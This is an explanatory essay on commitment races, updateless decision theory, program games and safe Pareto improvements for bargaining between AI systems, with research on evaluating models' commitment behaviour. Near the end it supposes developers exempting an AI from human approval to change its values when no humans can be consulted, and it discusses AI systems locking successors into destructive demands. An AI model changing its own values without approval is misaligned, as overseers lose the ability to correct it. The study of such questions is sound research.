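One of Soto's readers suggested that an updateless Alice who learns that Bob has committed to daring should dare often enough to make him wish he had coordinated with her, rather than simply swerve.

In this game Alice would not have to dare very often to deter Bob. If she dares with probability x when he bullies her, he gets −10x on average. He would have got −0.5 if both had swerved, so bullying leaves him worse off when x is above 1/20. At that level Alice gets about −1.45 on average against a bully, compared with −1 if she always swerved, which is a small loss if it deters most bullies.

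Soto asked why Alice would still want to resist once she knows that Bob is going to dare, and suspected that she would do so out of some intrinsic concern for fairness or for what would have happened in other circumstances. An updateless Alice could instead answer that resisting was the best policy according to her prior. But that answer depends on her prior being right that bullies will foresee her resistance and care about it. Soto also objected that Bob might respond with a cleverer move, such as punishing anyone whose idea of fairness is too far from his own. Whether Alice should expect this also depends on her prior.

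A comment on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* suggested a more aggressive version, in which an updateless agent crashes into an opponent who turned himself into a madman because he expected the agent to swerve for madmen. This could give the opponent a reason not to become a madman in the first place. Another commenter objected that the particular agent proposed would not behave this way, because it chooses whatever it can prove to be best. If it had far more computing power than its human opponent, it could simulate him, see that he was not going to swerve, and swerve itself. The first commenter agreed. To crash into the madman, the agent would have to disregard what it had proved about him, and nobody knows how to make an agent do that in general.

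### Refusing to look

If knowing what Bob will do weakens Alice's position, perhaps she should decide what to do before she models him, as *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* recommends. It argues that no intelligent agent can irrevocably commit to an ultimatum and be sure that others will notice before they choose their own, so it has to choose a demand compatible with theirs, such as half of whatever is at stake.

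The author added two notes within days. By 13 April 2025 the author gave the solution only a 75% chance of working, because agents might accidentally imagine each other too accurately while deciding what to commit to. By 16 April the author had found a "potentially fatal flaw". Suppose Alice is firm except that she will yield to an agent that turned itself into a rock before it could have known that she would make this exception. The exception spares her some crashes, and it doesn't encourage anyone to become a rock, because she won't yield to an agent that was counting on it. So Alice seems to have no reason not to make it. But then an agent that turns itself into a rock without thinking things through may win, which would restart the commitment race.

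The author still defends a way to keep a small clash from becoming a large one. Two agents split a pie, and each commits in advance to demanding 51%. Each also commits to destroying whatever the other has above 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each retaliates against the other's retaliation until both end up with 47%, so a slight overlap in their demands destroys 6% of the pie.

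The same rule is much harsher when demands overlap by more. If each agent demands 60%, lowering the ceiling on the other's share to 40%, each ends up with 20% and they destroy more than half the pie. The author expects superintelligent agents to guess each other's demands well enough to avoid this. But *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, uses the same demands to show how things could go wrong. In its example, two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may be locked in before they find out. Refusing to look at the other's commitment does not help here, because neither system looked before making its own.

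### Does selection favour updateless agents?

Agents might still come to reason alike if training, competition or the need to survive eliminated those that reasoned differently. Soto gives a reason to expect updateless agents to be among those eliminated. An agent that commits to aggression bets heavily on its prior, and will do very well if others turn out to be timid and badly if they don't. An updateful agent can wait, respond to what the others do and avoid the crash.

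Soto compares this to betting. Suppose a gambler can bet at even odds on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. He maximises his expected wealth by staking everything on heads at every toss, but he will almost certainly be ruined within ten tosses. A gambler who follows the Kelly rule stakes a fifth of his money each time, which maximises its long-run growth rate, and he is likely to last much longer.

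Something similar can happen in Chicken even if Alice's prior is accurate. Suppose 98% of drivers really do swerve. Daring then has the higher expected payoff in every game, but over 100 games she has an 87% chance of crashing at least once. If a crash is fatal, a more timid driver will probably outlive her.

But Soto points out that updateful agents may lose most of their resources to agents that exploit them. A driver who always yields survives every game but keeps getting −1. Soto doesn't claim to know which effect would be stronger, either in training a single AI system or in competition between several. The answer may even depend on accidents of a system's history.

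DiGiovanni is sceptical of the common claim that agents that consider more than the causal effects of their actions will outcompete those that don't, and is equally sceptical that updateless agents will outcompete updateful ones. On this view, selection favours agents that others treat well after observing them. An updateful agent can become one by making a visible commitment, and doesn't need to act as though it had made commitments that it hadn't. If the stranger with the coin asks for $100 without warning, an agent that pays loses $100 and gains nothing.

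A reader objected that agents who refuse to pay have lower expected winnings before the toss. DiGiovanni replied that the example was about an agent that finds itself being asked, with no earlier chance to commit. This reply is incomplete, because if such strangers were common and predicted well, updateless agents would collect on tails as well as pay on heads, and grow richer on average. DiGiovanni's argument is stronger when applied to bargaining. If other agents make their demands before they can observe Alice's commitment to fairness, the commitment cannot influence them, and DiGiovanni sees no strong reason for selection to favour it.

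The same reader saw an inconsistency and asked why updateful agents would have any trouble bargaining if they can make all the useful commitments. DiGiovanni answered that an agent's commitment to whatever would have been best ex ante does not make its opponents choose the Fair Policy too. Past success also does not guarantee that an agent has found the right way to bargain. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, argue that a good record is evidence only if there is reason to think that whatever produced it will still be at work in the new situation. An agent that has done well against opponents who yield therefore has little evidence about how it will do against an agent like itself.

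### How worried are the critics?

Soto denies that several optimistic claims about superintelligent systems are more than 80% likely, and personally puts them below 50%. The claims are that most of these systems will converge on the same degree of updatelessness, that this degree will be high, that they can all reason from roughly the same position of ignorance, and that they will easily reach Pareto-optimal bargains without falling into commitment races. Agents that fail to coordinate easily may still manage it with difficulty, so Soto's doubts are not a forecast of war. When a reader pressed the point, Soto said that agents who deal with each other directly may well manage to model one another and each carry out their part of a joint plan, and that this was perhaps among the most likely of the claims.

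Soto argues that intelligence alone does not guarantee that superintelligent systems will coordinate. As a Go system improves, it can beat humans more easily, but it gains no advantage over a copy of itself. Soto suggests that bargaining is more like playing the copy, because greater intelligence helps agents find ways to take a little more as well as ways to cooperate. Optimists must assume that the ability to cooperate will outgrow the ability to take more.

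DiGiovanni sounds more hopeful, and expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict. Aggressive demands are generally riskier than fair ones because a narrower range of agents will accept them, and evolution tends to produce a liking for fairness. In the exchange with Kokotajlo, DiGiovanni added that an agent would probably want to risk a clash only if it had little to lose and its values were quite extreme by human standards. But AI systems may have values very unlike human ones, and DiGiovanni does not think anyone can be sure that they would find the risk too great.

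## Programs that can renegotiate: limiting the damage of incompatible demands

If two AI systems have each bound a successor to demand 60% of a resource, neither can back down after discovering the other's commitment. Each could instead include an escape clause, committing to demand 60% unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. But DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* warns that an opponent who knew of the clause could exploit it by demanding more, so each system may prefer a commitment without one.

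DiGiovanni and colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk propose leaving incompatible demands as they are and making the resulting conflict less destructive. This requires agents that can read each other's commitments, a setting that game theorists study using program games.

### Programs that read each other

In a program game, the players simultaneously submit programs to act on their behalf, and each program can read the others before it acts. Suppose the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. In 1984, the economist Preston McAfee devised a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If Alice and Bob both submit this program, each gets 2. If only Bob submits it, his program defects and Alice gets at most 1.

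Alice doesn't need an unusual decision theory to see the advantage. As *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out, an agent that cares only about the causal effects of its actions will defect if its only options are to cooperate or defect. But submitting McAfee's program causes Bob's copy to cooperate, because his program reads hers. Requiring identical code is brittle, so later designs cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate.

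But reading each other's code does not settle a bargaining problem. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of Alice and Bob, whose AI assistants must agree on a time for a meeting. Alice gets 3 and Bob gets 1 if they meet in the first slot, and the reverse if they meet in the second. Each gets 1 if they meet in the third. If the assistants name different slots, Alice and Bob don't meet and both get 0.

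Suppose Alice thinks Bob's program is one of two kinds. With probability r, it gives way to a program that always names the first slot, but insists on the second slot against any other program. Otherwise, it insists on the second slot against every program. Always naming the first slot is then worth 3r to Alice, and any other program is worth at most 1, so she insists on the first slot if r is above 1/3. If Bob has similar beliefs about Alice, he insists on the second slot and they never meet.

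### Meeting in the middle

Yudkowsky proposed a way to limit the damage when two sides disagree about what is fair. Each side first offers the outcome it considers fair. A side whose offer is refused makes further offers, each worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side. In his example, the first offer is worth 100 to each side, the second is worth 98 to the proposer and 99 to the other side, and the third is worth 96 to the proposer and 98 to the other side.

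Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 units and each believes their own fair share is 60. They make successive offers, and for every 10 units a side gives up, it also offers the other side 1 unit less. Their offers meet when each gets about 38, and the rest is wasted. If Alice had started by asking for 70, they would have met at about 37 for her and 27 for Bob. Her larger demand would have reduced Bob's share by about 11 units, but it would also have reduced hers by about 1, so she has no reason to exaggerate. In a variant proposed by Stuart Armstrong, each new offer is exactly as good for the other side as the last, so both would get 40 if they started at 60.

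DiGiovanni accepts that the procedure works if both sides agree to use it, but doubts that they always will. For example, an AI called Friendly might have the goals its designers intended, while another, called Clippy, does not. Clippy is very confident that Friendly will back down, and doesn't regard conflict as especially bad. Clippy declines to join the procedure because, if it joined, Friendly would know that the worst kind of conflict was ruled out and might demand more.

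Friendly could promise to demand no more if Clippy joins than if it stays out. But Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had stayed out, which may be harder than verifying an ordinary commitment. DiGiovanni suspects that Clippy is wrong to be so confident of winning, but says that this would need a separate argument.

### Renegotiating after a clash

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, two countries that would otherwise go to war over territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the territory as it would have had of winning the war. The idea comes from Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), which considers players who send representatives to play for them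 and cannot put probabilities on how the representatives will play.

There may be many such improvements, and the countries may disagree about which to use. For instance, the weaker country might accept only an even lottery. Each country might also refuse to take part for the same reason as Clippy, even though both would gain if both did.

DiGiovanni and colleagues address both difficulties with programs that can renegotiate. Each player starts with the program it would have used anyway, called its default, and adds a renegotiation routine. If the other program has no such routine, the player's program simply runs its default. If both have one, they proceed as follows:

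1. They work out what would happen if the two defaults played each other.
2. If the result is not Pareto-optimal, each program names a set of outcomes that it would accept instead, all of them at least as good for both players as the default result.
3. If the two sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks an outcome from the overlap that cannot be improved for one player without hurting the other, except by going outside the overlap.
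4. If the sets don't overlap, the default result stands.

Because each program names a set, the players don't have to choose exactly the same replacement. Each program can also adjust its set to the other program. Without this adjustment, Alice might add a modest outcome to protect herself against a stubborn Bob, and then end up with that outcome when facing a more generous Bob who would have accepted something she liked better.

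How much this guarantees depends on the Pareto-optimal outcomes available. Each player has a lowest payoff among those outcomes, and DiGiovanni and colleagues call the pair of these lowest payoffs the Pareto meet minimum. They show that, under their assumptions, each player can expect at least its own payoff in that pair.

Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 units, of which 40 are useful only to Alice, 40 are useful only to Bob, and 20 are in dispute. If their demands are incompatible, both get nothing. The Pareto-optimal deals run from 40 for Alice and 60 for Bob to 60 for Alice and 40 for Bob, so each gets at least 40 in any of them. Each program demands 60 by default, and these demands are incompatible. But Alice's program will also accept any outcome that gives Bob exactly 40 and Alice at least 40, and Bob's will also accept any that gives Alice exactly 40 and Bob at least 40. The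 only outcome both programs will accept is 40 each, with the disputed units left unused.

Alice can safely make this offer because Bob gets no more from it than from giving in to her completely, so he gains nothing by holding out. If she were also willing to split the disputed units evenly after a clash, he would have a reason to refuse her terms, because he could get 50 by doing so.

The same method works in the game of Chicken described earlier. Each driver's worst Pareto-optimal outcome is to swerve while the other dares, which is worth −1. Two programs that would otherwise crash, for −10 each, can settle on an outcome worth −1 to each, such as both swerving and each paying a small fine.

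The guarantee is much weaker when everything is in dispute. If the Pareto-optimal deals run from 0–100 to 100–0, each player's lowest payoff among them is 0, so the guarantee helps only if a clash is worse than total surrender. For example, if war would leave each side at −50, the guarantee raises each side's payoff to 0. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, gives the example of mutually assured destruction. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, the method rules out annihilation.

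DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that renegotiating repeatedly need not help players do better. Suppose Alice expects Bob to concede almost everything in the last round if she makes only tiny concessions until then. If Bob expects the same of her, they can finish barely above the guaranteed minimum, however many rounds they play.

### What the players must believe

The result assumes that the players know each other's payoffs, can read each other's programs perfectly, and choose their programs independently. It also assumes that a player picks the program that accepts more outcomes when two look equally good. The rule for choosing from the overlap must never leave anyone worse off when outcomes that are better for everyone are added.

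Each player must also be certain that the others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. When Alice adds the outcomes that give Bob exactly 40, she must be sure that he won't withdraw outcomes she would have preferred in response. DiGiovanni and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable because her addition gives him no incentive to withdraw them.

Under these assumptions, Clippy's worry largely disappears. Clippy can read Friendly's program and see that Friendly makes the same demand whether or not Clippy renegotiates, and Friendly cannot raise the demand after seeing that Clippy has joined. But the solution depends on the kind of verification that DiGiovanni earlier described as difficult.

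In the agenda, DiGiovanni also acknowledges a flaw that Lukas Finnveden pointed out in the 2024 algorithm. The algorithm offers its fallback to any program that uses the same kind of renegotiation, however aggressively, so an opponent has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Withholding the fallback from such opponents looks like a simple fix, but DiGiovanni has not yet formally confirmed that it works. Agents might also base their demands on crude information, such as whether an opponent renegotiates at all, because they fear that using more detailed information would let others exploit them. An opponent that refuses to renegotiate might then bargain harder against those that do.

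### Safer clashes and bolder demands

Renegotiation reduces the damage from any given pair of incompatible demands, but it may also encourage players to demand more. In Chicken, suppose both drivers know that a crash will be renegotiated to a payoff of −1 each. If Bob swerves, Alice gets 0 by daring and −0.5 by swerving. If he dares, she gets −1 either way. Daring is now never worse than swerving for either driver. Two drivers who would both have swerved, for −0.5 each, may now both dare and get −1 each.

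DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks, and considers two conditions that might prevent it. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demand as it would have if its opponent had not joined the renegotiation. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demand as it would have if it had known beforehand that the opponent would not join. For example, an agent that demands 60% whether or not the opponent joins, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known the opponent would stay out, meets the first condition but not the second.

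In the 2024 result, players choose their programs independently, so they meet the first condition automatically. It is an open question whether they also need to meet the second. If they do, the timing of commitments matters more, because an agent that already expects renegotiation to protect it may set its demands too high.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

Requiring agents to read each other's programs is demanding, especially when an agent is a government or a person. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) looks for safe Pareto improvements that need less transparency. It studies commitments that others can check by watching the players' actions, so that courts or the fear of a bad reputation can enforce them.

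One kind is a promise not to take certain actions. In their example, Alice is a contract lawyer who can hide loopholes in the fine print, so Bob protects himself by insisting on a simple contract, which is worse for both. If she credibly promises not to use loopholes, he can accept a more flexible contract. Each then gains one unit whatever combination of demands they make.

Another kind is a token game, in which players write down their moves and reveal them together, having agreed in advance how each result will determine what they really do. Sauerberg and Oesterheld imagine two countries disputing a newly navigable seaway. Each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. The payoffs are these:

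| | Playing directly | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| **Both announce** | 2 each | 3.2 each |
| **Only one sends its navy** | 5 for that country, 0 for the other | 5 for that country, 2 for the other |
| **Both send their navies** | −10 each | −4 each |

If both countries write "navy" in the token game, they toss a coin to decide whether to fight or share control, so each country's expected payoff is −4 instead of −10. Every token payoff is 0.6 times the original payoff plus 2, so the countries face the same strategic problem on a different scale. If they play the token game the same way they would have played the original, neither can end up worse off by switching.

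The countries can raise the other payoffs because they have options they would not normally use. Each could claim the whole seaway, including the other's territory. If both do this and only one sends its navy, the total payoff is higher than in any outcome of the original dispute. The token game includes these outcomes in a lottery.

The drivers in the earlier game of Chicken have no such options, and a theorem by Sauerberg and Oesterheld implies that no token game can safely improve on theirs. Several of the drivers' outcomes are already Pareto-optimal, so the payoffs for those outcomes must stay the same. A rescaling that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves every payoff unchanged, including the −10 for a crash. Players can agree to replace only the crash if they can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, but token games avoid the need for that kind of transparency.

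### Keeping the option open

Even if renegotiation would benefit everyone, someone may rule it out before it is needed. DiGiovanni gives an example involving surrogate goals, another kind of safe Pareto improvement. An AI gives its successor a new goal, which the successor cares about slightly more than the original one, so that opponents will threaten the new goal instead. If an opponent carries out the threat, nothing the first AI cared about is lost.

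Suppose developers try to keep an AI under control by forbidding it to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then wiped out humanity, the AI could never get approval to adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could avoid this by making an exception for surrogate goals when it is impossible to consult any humans.

Soto has suggested that people could safely teach an early artificial general intelligence about safe Pareto improvements. The AI would not learn from this what a particular opponent has demanded, so the knowledge should not weaken its bargaining position the way learning of an opponent's commitment can. A different proposal, nicknamed "boomerang", would make every commitment provisional for a fixed period. Before the period ended, each agent would decide whether to keep its commitment, and the agent that committed later could make its decision depend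 on the other's.

The Center on Long-Term Risk also plans to test whether current AI models would rule out safe Pareto improvements by mistake. Its researchers will look for models that make or recommend hasty irreversible commitments, overlook a safe Pareto improvement where one is clearly advisable, or misunderstand the idea even after reading about it. The tests will begin with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. The researchers also want to see whether giving models material about safe Pareto improvements improves their behaviour.

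This work has begun. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* announced a brief report on initial tests of models' willingness to make commitments, and DiGiovanni's *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) sets out next steps and a rough idea of what should count as an unambiguous failure. DiGiovanni had already noted in the agenda that, in the Center's experience, current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even when given substantial background. DiGiovanni also cautions there that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining situations, and that present models may be a poor guide to future models.
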